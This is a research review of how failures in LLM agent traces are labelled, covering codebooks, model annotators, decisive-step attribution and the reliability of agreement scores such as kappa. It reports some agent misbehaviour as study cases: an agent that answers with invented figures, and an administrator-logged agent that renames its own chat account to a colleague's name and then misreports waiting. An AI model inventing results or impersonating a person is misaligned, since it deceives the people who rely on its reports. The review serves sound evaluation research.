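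The two methods differ in more than how much GPT-5.4 reads at once. The span-by-span version also uses detailed rating scales, many separate calls and extra checks on the whole run, and any of these might have helped. But the whole-trace judge had two advantages, because it was given TRAIL's categories directly and the comparison left out traces that were too long for it. Madvil and colleagues also found faults in the human labels, so even a perfect judge might not match all of them.

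One of their examples shows why both kinds of check are needed. An agent asked to find airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video never found them and answered with invented numbers. Human annotators identified four problems in the trace: badly formed tool calls, poor searching, wasted effort and the invented answer. Both the single-span and whole-run ratings caught the invented answer, but only the single-span ratings caught the badly formed calls, and only the whole-run ratings caught the poor searching and wasted effort.

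However, the single-span ratings were not fully coherent. GPT-5.4 gave the final answer 2 out of 5 for reasoning, but in its explanation it called the invented figures correct and praised their format. A developer who read only that explanation would not have learned what was wrong.

Other researchers also break the task into steps. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which checks each step of a failed run against a set of rules and logs the violations with evidence. A model then uses the log to identify the critical step and categorize the cause. To test the system, the AgentRx team labeled 115 failed runs by hand.

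Whole-trace labeling is still in use. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), a separate instance of Claude read each trace from beginning to end before filling in a record. Software confirmed that all 96 completed records had the right format and used only permitted categories, but this check could not detect mistaken diagnoses. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for 2.

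### Codebooks that models write

In all of these projects, a person could still have written the codebook. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) have models write it too. Several of them worked on MAST, but they now argue that no fixed list can cover failures peculiar to one system. For example, a science agent might need a category for derivations that are numerically consistent but break a law of physics, which a general codebook would probably not include.

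AdaMAST reads the traces of a single system and drafts categories for failures of the system as a whole, of a particular agent role, and of subject knowledge. It then removes duplicate categories and those with no evidence in the traces. Across 203 codebooks made this way, the median length was 20 categories.

Four models then test the draft codebook on five traces that weren't used to write it. Each model lists the errors it finds, and only errors listed by at least two models are kept. The models assign each of these errors to one of the three areas and to a category, then discuss their disagreements for up to two rounds. AdaMAST accepts the codebook if the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 for the areas and a separate coverage score is at least 0.70. If not, it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again with five more traces, for up to five rounds.

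The procedure resembles the human rounds behind MAST, but agreement of 0.75 is easier to reach here because the models sort errors into three broad areas instead of 14 categories, and they reconcile their lists of errors before sorting them. The models may also share the same mistakes. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the test shows whether models can apply a codebook consistently, not whether its categories are correct.

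Human labels for TRAIL's GAIA traces provided a check on the models' correctness. Four models labeled the traces twice, once with TRAIL's own categories and once with 29 categories that AdaMAST had drafted without seeing the human labels. To compare the model and human labels, all of them were grouped into reasoning, planning and system errors. Kappa between the model and human labels was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. It reached 0.725 when the models also had to cite a span for each error and discuss their answers.

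The 0.682 depends on a lenient rule that counted an area as present if even one model marked it. When at least two models had to agree, the figure fell to 0.50. The 0.725 already uses the stricter rule, so it is the more robust result.

Agreement was much lower on the detailed categories. The models' joint labels matched the human labels with a kappa of only about 0.34, while pairs of models agreed with each other at 0.59 to 0.79. The models often agreed on labels that the human annotators did not choose, so a high kappa among models is poor evidence that people would choose the same labels.

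A codebook might help developers even if its labels differ from those of human experts. In one test, the coding agent SWE-agent tried to fix 50 software bugs. It fixed 25 with no prompt to review its work, 30 when it reviewed its work in free text, 34 when it used MAST as a checklist and 35 when it used AdaMAST's model-written codebook. Having a list of failures seems to have helped, but a difference of one bug is too small to show that AdaMAST's list was better than MAST's.

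*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the method that the MAST experts followed by hand. In its system, AutoTraceGT, one model attaches short descriptions to parts of a trace, each with a quotation as evidence. A second model groups the descriptions from a batch of traces into categories, and a third merges these into a running codebook. The system stops when two rounds in a row add almost no new categories.

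Lu and colleagues compared the results with codebooks that human experts had written after reading about 500 traces from each of three benchmarks. These included ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, and WebShop, which simulates an online store.

| | Human categories recovered | Model categories with a human counterpart | Traces whose human explanation fits a model category |
|---|---|---|---|
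| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

The percentages in the first column are best treated as approximate, since none corresponds to a whole number of categories (75% of the 15 human categories for ALFWorld would be 11.25). They also measure something easier than labeling, because a codebook gets credit for containing a suitable category even if a model would not apply it to the right traces.

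Some of the categories with no counterpart in the human codebook look useful. In the GAIA traces, AutoTraceGT found agents that announced a change of plan and then never carried it out. The human codebook sorted failures by which part of the agent's thinking went wrong, so it had no category for a gap between planning and acting.

GPT-5 also decided which human and model categories matched, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages depend on its judgment. They warn that models from different companies may miss the same things, and they recommend that people treat the categories as hypotheses and review them before drawing conclusions.

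## The case that one failure has several valid explanations

A better codebook or a stronger model can only raise agreement if there is one answer to agree on. In and colleagues think many failures have several valid answers, because competent people can disagree about how the agents should have done the task. If so, annotators who settle on a single label discard information a developer could use. Most of the evidence concerns the decisive step rather than the failure category.

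### One agent and one step for each failure

Who&When, released in 2025, contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with one responsible agent and one decisive step. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, whose agents browse the web, read files and write code. The other 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled for each question. If correcting any one of several errors would have made the run succeed, the earliest is labeled as the decisive step.

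Three experts divided up the logs and marked the labels they were unsure about, which made up 17% to 26% of the labels, depending on the expert and the kind of system. When the experts voted on one another's unsure labels, they disagreed in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on the pair. They discussed these cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The benchmark's creators conceded that judging which of several mistakes was the most serious can be subjective, but every run got a single answer.

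GPT-4o did badly against these labels. Depending on the method, it found the decisive step in 12.5% to 25.5% of the automatically assembled runs, while random guessing would find it in 19%. In the Magentic-One runs, it found the step in 3.5% to 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. In 2025 many researchers concluded that language models could barely locate failures.

That conclusion is out of date. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.6% on the automatically assembled runs and 34.5% on Magentic-One. Its method finds unusual steps from the internal activations of a small open model, then shifts some of the blame to the earlier steps they depended on. The paper uses the same single labels, so the labels alone can't explain the poor early results, though it calls such annotations "costly and often ambiguous".

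### What three experts marked on their own

In and colleagues built MP-Bench to see how much experts differ when they are not asked to agree. Its 289 logs come from the same two kinds of system as those in Who&When. After an interview and a trial annotation, they hired three specialists through the freelance site Upwork, each with at least five years of experience in AI. The experts worked separately. For each step they marked as a failure, they wrote a reason and what the agent should ideally have done.

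Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague also marked it 48% of the time. These percentages exclude steps that nobody marked, so raw agreement across all steps would be higher.

To show how such differences arise, In and colleagues describe two analysts reading the same log. One expects the agents to search the web first, while the other thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. Suppose the agents start with code that contains a bug, and the bug leads to a wrong answer. The first analyst would mark the decision to write code as the error and give a web search as the ideal action. The second would accept that decision and mark the bug.

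Either change might have produced the right answer, and they suggest different repairs. A developer could change the planning agent's instructions or make the coding agent test its programs. If the analysts had to agree on one label, the record would leave out one of these repairs.

Many datasets still give each run only one label. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models each named a root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on 346, and people reviewed the other 384. Runs on which the models disagreed ended up with the same kind of label as those on which all three agreed.

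The idea of keeping disagreement as data comes largely from work on subjective tasks such as labeling hate speech, where annotators' judgments depend partly on their values. Agent failures differ because a developer can often test an explanation by making the proposed correction and running the agents again. If two analysts propose different corrections and each makes the run succeed on its own, both explanations are valid, but if only one does, the other analyst was probably wrong. MP-Bench contains the experts' proposed corrections but no reruns to test them.

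### Scoring models against a ranking

Because there is no single right answer, the MP-Bench team ranks the steps in each log by the share of experts who marked them. A step that all three experts marked comes first, as the most urgent to fix, and steps that only one marked come last. The team also runs a model on each log three times and ranks the steps by how many runs included them.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) compares the two rankings. A model earns more points for steps that more experts marked, and a step earns fewer points the lower it appears in the model's list. Suppose step 1 gets votes from all three experts, step 3 gets two votes, and steps 2 and 4 get one each. A model ranks step 3 first, then step 1, then step 5, which no expert marked.

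| Position | Votes divided by | Ideal order | Points | Model's order | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Step 1 (3 votes) | 3.00 | Step 3 (2 votes) | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | Step 3 (2 votes) | 1.26 | Step 1 (3 votes) | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.00 | Step 2 (1 vote) | 0.50 | Step 5 (0 votes) | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.32 | Step 4 (1 vote) | 0.43 | none | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | | **5.19** | | **3.89** |

The model's nDCG is 3.89 / 5.19, or 0.75. If step 1 were the only accepted answer and the model could name only one step, it would have named step 3 and scored zero.

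The results below count only the first five positions and weight votes as in the example.

| | Magentic-One | Automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Nearly all the models did much better than chance. The exception was o3-mini, which scored no better than a random ranking on the automatically assembled teams, but beat chance on a version of the score that favors unanimous steps.

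In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from its single labels rather than from weak models. But MP-Bench also used newer models, combined three readings of each log, and gave partial credit for a list of steps, any of which could have improved the results. A cleaner test would score the same answers against both a single label and a ranking.

They also point out that a model names different steps when it reads the same log several times, much as the experts did, and they take this as further evidence of multiple perspectives, but a model that was guessing would vary too. Their comparison of different models is more persuasive. Models disagreed with one another more than with their own repeated answers, and combining three models worked better than asking one model three times. On Magentic-One, the best trio scored 0.50 and the best single model scored 0.44 on the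 version of the score that favors unanimous steps.

### Disagreement that a rule might have prevented

Some of the low overlap in MP-Bench may come from unclear instructions rather than differences in perspective. MP-Bench deliberately gave the experts no guiding viewpoint so that each would form an independent one, but its written guide asked whether each action was correct or incorrect, which is not the same as whether the action caused the failure. One expert might mark a clumsy search that delayed the agents by a minute and another might let it pass, even if they agreed about what caused the run to fail.

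The guide also told the experts to mark every repetition of an error. If an agent ran the same useless search five times and one expert overlooked the fourth, the resulting disagreement would be due to inattention. Disagreement over the 56.1% of steps that only one expert marked could therefore come from different strategies, stricter standards or oversights. Only disagreements that come from different strategies support the case for several valid explanations.

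The experts' notes could help distinguish disagreements about strategy from oversights. If two experts propose incompatible plans, they probably disagree about strategy. An expert who missed a repeated error will usually have described the same error elsewhere in the log. In and colleagues do not report how many disagreements were of each kind. They had GPT-5.1 merge the experts' notes on each step into one explanation. In the ranking, a sound minority view and a mistake both count as one vote.

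Asking everyone the same question would probably remove some of the disagreement, but not all of it. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators each had to name a decisive step, and they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 before discussing their answers.

### Failures with two decisive steps, or none

A failure can also have several valid explanations regardless of what annotators prefer. Suppose one agent reports a wrong population figure and a second agent skips a check that would have caught it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so both fit the Who&When definition of decisive.

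*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) shows why testing steps one at a time is misleading here. The wrong figure looks fully responsible for the failure if the check stays skipped, but harmless if the check takes place. The paper uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to average a step's effect over these situations. The wrong figure's effect is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so it gets half the responsibility, and the skipped check gets the other half.

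A benchmark that allows only one answer needs a rule for choosing among valid explanations. Who&When takes the earliest qualifying step. The automated method in *DeFA* (2026) instead compares how directly each candidate explains the failure and how strong the evidence for it is. Two annotators, each following a different one of these rules, could label the same run differently without either misreading it.

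Other failures have no decisive step, in the sense of an action that ruined the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures by an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B that served simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the correct outcome, and only 66 failures (11.1%) had one. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label marked the point where it gave up. The share of failures with such an action depends heavily on the agent and the task, and was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom support.

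When a model disagreed with these labels, it was often because it didn't know the convention. Mistral-Small-24B matched the labeled step in 41% of one set of airline failures, and in 85% once Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step. In another set, the same instruction raised the figure from 5% to 31%. These gains are good evidence for writing such rules down. But the rule only settles which step gets the label, and an earlier mistake may still have helped make the agent give up.

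### The earliest deviation and the decisive step

Annotators may also differ because they are answering different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it changed its own account name to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

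An annotator looking for the earliest deviation that led to the failure would mark the decision to rename the account. One looking for a step whose correction would have saved the run might mark the misdirected message, since the real Alex Turner could still have answered. One interested in recovery might mark the 81 turns in which the agent never checked whom it had written to.

The researchers compared the experts' decisive step with the earliest deviation in 88 Who&When runs. Claude had identified the earliest deviation in each run without seeing the experts' labels. The two steps matched in 40 runs. Claude's step came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps. Usually this was because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agents acted on at the experts' step, in which case both labels can be right.

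The two labels are harder to reconcile in the other 11 runs, where Claude's step came after the decisive one. The researchers checked these runs by hand and found that in most of them the agents had repaired the labeled error, and a different fault had reached the final answer. If the repair was complete, correcting the labeled step would not have saved the run, so the human label looks wrong. Claude may also have been wrong in some of the 88 runs, and the researchers have no figure for how often humans agree with its labels.

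They also found failures that blaming an agent could not properly explain. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the agent in charge and ended the run. In 25 of these, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the Who&When experts blamed an agent other than the one in charge, usually the one browsing the web. That agent may well have made mistakes earlier, but the experts had to name an agent and had no label for the crash.

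*Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, avoids relying on human judgment by planting the failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then introduces an error, which has produced 12,326 failed runs where the first error is known. This method doesn't establish whether an agent could have rescued the run at a later step, so an annotator asked about missed chances to recover could still give a different answer.

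## How much a reported agreement score proves

Supporters of refined codebooks and supporters of model annotators both rely on a few published scores. The most widely reused is the kappa of 0.77 that Cemri and colleagues found between o1's MAST labels and the experts'. *Ask Your Advisor* used it in October 2026 as a reference point for its own labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's online dataset, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, republishes o1's labels for 1,242 traces, about 17,000 yes/no labels in total, and describes o1 as "calibrated to kappa=0.77 with human experts". That kappa was measured on five traces, or possibly ten.

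### How few decisions lie behind 0.77

Cemri and colleagues report o1's scores without the underlying counts, but a reader can estimate them. Precision was 0.833, or 10 out of 12, and recall was 0.77, or 10 out of 13. In the smallest table that fits these scores, o1 and the experts both marked 10 failures, o1 alone marked 2, and the experts alone marked 3. Accuracy was 0.94, so those five disagreements are about 6% of all decisions.

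| Reconstruction | Experts: present | Experts: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1: present** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **o1: absent** | 3 | 69 | 72 |
| **Total** | 13 | 71 | 84 |

Kappa for this table is 0.77, which matches the published value. The table contains 84 decisions, but five traces and 14 categories would give 70, with an accuracy of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.76. Human labels that the MAST team later released show that the codebook still had 17 categories in rounds 2 and 3, which may explain the difference, since five traces would then give 85 decisions. Changing the table's 69 to 70 brings the total to 85 and leaves all the rounded scores unchanged.

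The released labels also affect how to interpret the human agreement scores. The kappas of 0.92 and 0.84 are for the 17-category version of MAST. Only a fourth round used the 14 published categories, and that round was presumably the test on Magentic-One and OpenManus, where kappa was 0.79.

An approximate standard error for kappa is

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of decisions) / (1 − chance agreement)

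With 85 decisions, observed agreement of 0.941 and chance agreement of 0.749, the standard error of kappa is about 0.10. The 95% interval is roughly two standard errors either way, or 0.57 to 0.97, which on McHugh's scale ranges from below "moderate" to "almost perfect". The paper's introduction says the comparison covered ten traces, although its methods section mentions only round 3. If the comparison did cover ten, doubling every count leaves the scores unchanged and narrows the interval to between 0.63 and 0.91.

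The benefit of adding worked examples to o1's prompt also depends on very few decisions. The scores without examples fit 8 marks made by both o1 and the experts, 4 by o1 alone and 5 by the experts alone. The one mismatch is precision, which would be 0.67 with these counts but is 0.68 in the paper. If the counts are right, the examples cut o1's errors from 9 to 5, which was enough to raise kappa from 0.58 to 0.77.

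The true interval is probably even wider, because the formula assumes that the 85 decisions are independent. If o1 overlooks part of a trace, it is likely to miss every failure there. Some failures also tend to occur together, and Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between categories. In o1's released labels, one ChatDev trace has at least nine categories marked, while the next has none of the first 12.

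Survey statisticians allow for such clusters by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of decisions per trace and r is the correlation between errors in the same trace. Nobody has measured r for MAST. If r were only 0.1, the variance would be 2.6 times as large, and the interval would run from about 0.45 to the maximum of 1.

Even 0.45 is far better than chance, so the test is decent evidence that o1 could apply much of the codebook. But the test is too small to show whether o1 was as consistent as a person. The team would have needed about 1,350 independent decisions, or nearly 100 traces with 14 categories, to narrow the interval to 0.05 either way. At half an hour per trace, each annotator would have spent about 50 hours.

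*Repair or Resample?* comes closer to that. Its three annotators labeled 536 cases and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 for the primary category, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.69.

### One kappa for many categories

If the experts marked only 13 failures in five traces, at least four of the 17 categories never appeared, so the score of 0.77 provides no evidence about those categories. More traces would help, but a single kappa for the whole codebook can still hide a category on which annotators agree no more than they would by chance.

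Suppose two annotators check 100 traces for repeated steps and withheld information. They mostly agree about repeated steps, but they never both mark withheld information in the same trace. Each annotator makes half of the unmatched marks.

| | Both yes | Only one yes | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Withheld information | 0 | 6 | 94 | −0.03 |
| Both categories pooled | 40 | 16 | 144 | 0.78 |

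The pooled kappa is almost as high as the kappa for repeated steps because the rarer failure adds only six disagreements, along with 94 traces in which neither annotator marked it.

Pooling categories can produce a respectable score even when agreement in every category is at chance. Two annotators might know that one failure occurs in 90% of traces and another in 10%, and mark each failure at random at those rates without opening a trace. They would agree on 82% of decisions in each category, the rate expected by chance, so both kappas would be 0. But half of their pooled answers would be yes, so chance agreement would be 50% and the pooled kappa would be 0.64, only because both annotators knew which failure was more common.

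The effect is smaller when categories are about equally common. The categories in Fei and colleagues' codebook are not equally common, since one type of failure turned up in 82.5% of traces. If Fei and colleagues pooled the decisions to calculate kappa, this effect may account for some of the 0.85 they reported.

An overall kappa can be higher than the kappa for any single label. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts conversations into those with a visible failure, an invisible one, a mixture or none. When annotators worked from the transcript alone, kappa was between 0.42 and 0.54 for each of the four labels, but the overall kappa was 0.62. Pooling the yes/no decisions for the four labels gives the same figure, while averaging the four kappas gives 0.46.

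The paper also reports agreement on individual types of failure. Annotators agreed on 93% to 94% of decisions about one type, "the drift", but kappa was only 0.28 to 0.32. Those figures imply that annotators applied the label to about one conversation in 20, and that when one applied it, the other did too about a third of the time. Raw agreement on "the death spiral" was only slightly higher, at 98% to 99%, but kappa was 0.68 to 0.80.

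Separate scores can also show that a good average is sound. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts labeled 330 cases in which several medical agents discussed a patient, and their average kappa was 0.76. The paper lists a kappa for each failure, and all are well above chance, including 0.88 for wrongly overruling a correct minority view and 0.65 for reasoning distorted by deference to authority.

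*Repair or Resample?* reports separate kappa scores, which show that annotators agreed much less on repeated or stalled progress (0.37) than on the primary category (0.62). The researchers responded by writing an explicit rule for repeated or stalled progress.

### When almost every answer is "correct"

Published agreement scores for the same set of labels sometimes seem to contradict each other. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs in which agents did scientific work, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned 626 of the run traces into graphs. The nodes are steps in the reasoning, such as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and the edges are links between them, such as evidence contradicting a hypothesis.

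Three experts then reviewed the graphs for 25 traces and judged whether Claude's nodes and edges were correct. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 92.6% of these judgments. Their mean kappa was 0.067, and their mean PABAK, which rescales raw agreement, was 0.853. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to prevalence, since the experts judged nearly everything correct, and conclude from PABAK that agreement was substantial.

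The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct how many edges each pair of experts rejected.

| Experts | Edges both judged | Rejected by at least one | Rejected by both | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 433 | 57 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.737 |
| 1 and 3 | 343 | 49 | 8 | 0.233 | 0.761 |
| 2 and 3 | 343 | 15 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.913 |

Prevalence explains part of the low kappa. Expert 2 rejected only one of 433 edges, so kappa for any pair that includes this expert was bound to be close to zero. The comparison between experts 1 and 3 is more informative because both rejected a fair number of edges. Of the 49 edges that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 8. PABAK is highest for experts 2 and 3, who rejected none of the same edges.

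The 92.6% is good evidence that experts seldom object to Claude's labels. The low kappa means there is little evidence that they object to the same labels. The review therefore can't be used to identify which labels are wrong. It also doesn't give a dependable error rate, since expert 1 rejected 12.9% of edges and expert 2 rejected 0.2%.

Ríos-García and colleagues also report 95.7% agreement between the experts and Claude, meaning that the experts accepted 95.7% of Claude's labels. Because this is higher than the 92.6% agreement among the experts, they conclude that Claude's labeling is within the range of human judgment. But two reviewers who each independently rejected 4.3% of labels at random would agree with each other 91.8% of the time. The experts' agreement would therefore be lower than the acceptance rate even if they had no shared idea of what a mistake looks like, so the comparison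 is not evidence that Claude labels as well as they do.

An expert who accepts or rejects existing edges also can't correct for missing ones, and the prompt told Claude to leave out any edge it was unsure about. Missing edges could considerably inflate the paper's best-known result, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, because the paper counts evidence as ignored when the graph doesn't link it to any later reasoning.

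### Checking labels instead of assigning them

The low revision rate that Deshpande and colleagues reported for TRAIL has a similar weakness as evidence of agreement. Reviewers changed 5.63% of the 444 spans from SWE-bench and 5.31% of the 697 from GAIA, or 62 of 1,141 in all.

Most of the 1,141 reviewed spans probably contained nothing to disagree about. Across all of TRAIL, only 29% of spans have any error marked, and at that rate about 330 of the reviewed spans would have one. If the changes were all in those spans, the reviewers altered nearly one in five of them.

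Checking existing labels also tends to produce fewer differences than labeling separately, because reviewers may leave a plausible label in place. Suppose two people working separately would label 20% of spans differently. If a reviewer considered the existing label clearly wrong in only a quarter of those cases, the revision rate would be 5%, about what TRAIL reports.

Missed errors are even harder to catch because nothing marks them for the reviewer, who has to read the trace as closely as the original annotator did to find them. Each of TRAIL's four rounds of checking took only about 20 minutes, less than the original labeling. Together, the rounds would have caught some errors that a single reviewer missed, but every reviewer after the first still started from someone else's labels.

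The revisions were also concentrated in a few categories. A third of the SWE-bench changes involved resource abuse (TRAIL's category for needlessly repeated tool calls), and another third involved invented statements or tool results. Repetition was the least reliable category in *Repair or Resample?* too, so disagreement on some categories is probably much higher than the 5% average.

Several machine-learning researchers reviewed these labels and left most of them unchanged, which is a reason to trust the dataset more than an unchecked one. To find out whether new annotators would produce the same labels, Deshpande and colleagues would have needed a second person to label some of the traces from scratch.

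### What to report alongside a score

Readers need to know what counts as one decision. In *Repair or Resample?*, three annotators read the same runs. All three chose the same primary category in 86% of cases, but they marked the same full set of categories in only 52%. Readers also need to know which measure was used. Ríos-García and colleagues call 92.6% a PABAK in one passage and raw agreement in another, and their table shows that it is raw agreement.

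A report should give the number of traces as well as the number of decisions, because 1,400 decisions from 100 traces are much better evidence than 1,400 from ten. For the same reason, researchers should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole traces rather than individual decisions.

Each category needs its own score, along with a count of how often each annotator marked it. With those counts, a reader can tell whether a low kappa reflects real disagreement or just one or two cases, as it did for expert 2. For very rare categories, only the counts may be worth reporting.

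Researchers should also say whether the labeling was blind, meaning that annotators saw neither each other's labels nor a model's, and whether they calculated the score before any discussion. *Repair or Resample?* calculates its score from the three initial sets of labels and excludes the final, adjudicated ones.

| | One decision | Amount compared | Score for each category | Interval | Labeled from scratch |
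|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, o1 test | One category in one trace | 5 or 10 traces | No | No | Yes |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | One of Claude's nodes or edges | 25 traces | Nodes and edges only | No | No |
| Deshpande and colleagues | One span | 63 traces | Share of changes only | No | No |
| *Repair or Resample?* | One failed run | 536 cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Publishing every annotator's original labels would let readers calculate most of this themselves. The MAST team has done so for 19 traces, with three sets of human labels for each.

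## Whether clearer definitions remove the disagreement

If annotators disagree because a codebook is vague, precise shared rules should remove most of the disagreement. But if many failures have several valid explanations, annotators should still disagree about which one to choose, unless a rule specifies one. Several 2026 studies gave annotators detailed written rules and measured agreement before any discussion, so their results show which decisions remained unreliable.

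### Finding the same mistake and classifying it differently

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 486 failed traces. Of these, 400 come from τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. Three trained annotators independently labeled each trace. Under the labeling rules, they had to choose the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, cite explicit evidence for it, and skip mistakes the agent later repaired.

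The annotators also recorded the phase in which the mistake happened, such as planning or verification. Finally, they categorized the mistake by whether it contradicted the task instructions, the earlier history of the run, or something else in the same step. Raw agreement in the table is the share of annotator pairs whose labels matched.

| | τ²-Bench: Fleiss' kappa | τ²-Bench: raw agreement | SWE-Bench Pro: Fleiss' kappa | SWE-Bench Pro: raw agreement |
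|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | 0.91 | 91.2% | 0.67 | 66.7% |
| Phase | 0.73 | 84.0% | 0.42 | 61.8% |
| Category | 0.41 | 68.9% | 0.38 | 52.4% |

The annotators agreed on the step far more often than on the category (91.2% versus 68.9%), even though a τ²-Bench trace has 29 steps on average and there are only a few categories. So in at least 22% of comparisons, two annotators chose the same step but put it in different categories because they disagreed about what the mistake contradicted.

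One mistake can fit two categories. Suppose an airline's agent is instructed to allow refunds only within 24 hours of booking, a tool shows that a booking is three days old, and the agent refunds it anyway. The refund breaks the instructions and ignores the tool's output, so an annotator could defend either category. A sentence in the codebook giving one category priority would settle most cases like this, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the codebook.

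Agreement on the step may be high partly because of the help annotators received. They saw which database requirements the agent had failed to meet, which would often point to the action that went wrong. They also saw three models' suggestions for the decisive step. Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestion matched the final label in 76.8% of the τ²-Bench traces. All the annotators saw the same suggestions, so they may have agreed partly by following them, and no comparison group worked without them.

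### The 24 traces that Qi and colleagues left out

The three annotators labeled 110 traces from SWE-Bench Pro. They all chose different steps on 24 of them, and Qi and colleagues excluded those and calculated agreement on the remaining 86. The exclusion makes sense for a benchmark that needs one answer per trace, but it raises the agreement score by removing the worst disagreements. At least one of the three pairs of labels matches on each remaining trace, so raw agreement could not have been lower than 33%, even if every match had been luck.

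Raw agreement can be recalculated with the excluded traces included. Raw agreement of 66.7% means the annotators were unanimous on about 43 of the 86 traces and split two to one on the other 43. The 24 excluded traces contribute no matching pairs.

(43 × 1 + 43 × 1/3 + 24 × 0) / 110 = 0.52

Each trace has about 120 steps to choose from, so chance agreement is close to zero and kappa would also be about 0.52 instead of 0.67. All three annotators chose the same step in only 39% of the 110 traces.

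The kappa of 0.38 for the category also looks too high. With raw agreement of 52.4%, it implies chance agreement of 23%. But with at most four categories, chance agreement would be 25% even if annotators used all four equally, and higher if one category dominated. Of the traces with an agreed category, 73% fell into a single one. The true kappa is therefore probably well below 0.38.

### Clear rules that give different answers

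The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also followed a written rule. Before discussion, they agreed more on the responsible agent (alpha of 0.72) than on the decisive step (0.64), since two annotators can choose different steps by the same agent. The paper describes dividing the traces evenly among three annotators but doesn't report how many traces more than one person labeled, so it is unclear how many these scores cover.

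*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators of coding agents a procedure as well as a definition. Annotators start from the failing test, find the step that produced the error, and ask which earlier decision led to it, working backward until no earlier step contains an error. The guidelines also cover awkward cases. For example, a partly correct change counts as incorrect, and a failed installation counts against the agent only if the agent could have avoided the problem.

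Conditions for using the codebook were close to ideal, because the annotators were the paper's authors, had the reference solutions, and could run the code to check ambiguous cases. Two people separately labeled a random 15% of the traces, and their kappa for the decisive step was 0.73. If kappa compared the step each person chose, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the traces. Li and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "incorrect" still involve interpretation, especially in long traces.

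The written rules also conflict with one another. In the earlier example, a second agent failed to check a wrong population figure. If checking was that agent's job, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* puts the decisive step at the skipped check, because the run could still have recovered until then. Qi and colleagues would choose the original error in the figure, as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, which is also the error in the figure.

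Two teams could therefore each have perfect internal agreement and still disagree with each other on every trace of this kind. High agreement is good evidence that a rule is clear but weak evidence that the failure had only one cause. The rise in agreement between MAST's rounds is also hard to interpret, because an edit to the codebook can either remove a misunderstanding or require annotators to use one of several valid answers.

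Some disagreements arise simply because information is missing. The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the prompts and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers could not reliably assign responsibility from such logs in at least 21% of cases. In one case, the researchers reran the system to restore the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. Fuller traces also helped models identify the decisive step, raising one method's accuracy from 17% to 30%. The paper does not measure whether people agree more when they have the inputs.

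### A yes/no question that divided four experts

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that each see half of a puzzle and have to talk to solve it. Four experts labeled 100 of the conversations without knowing which models took part or how well they scored. The experts shared a guide with definitions, borderline cases, worked examples and a reminder to judge each question separately.

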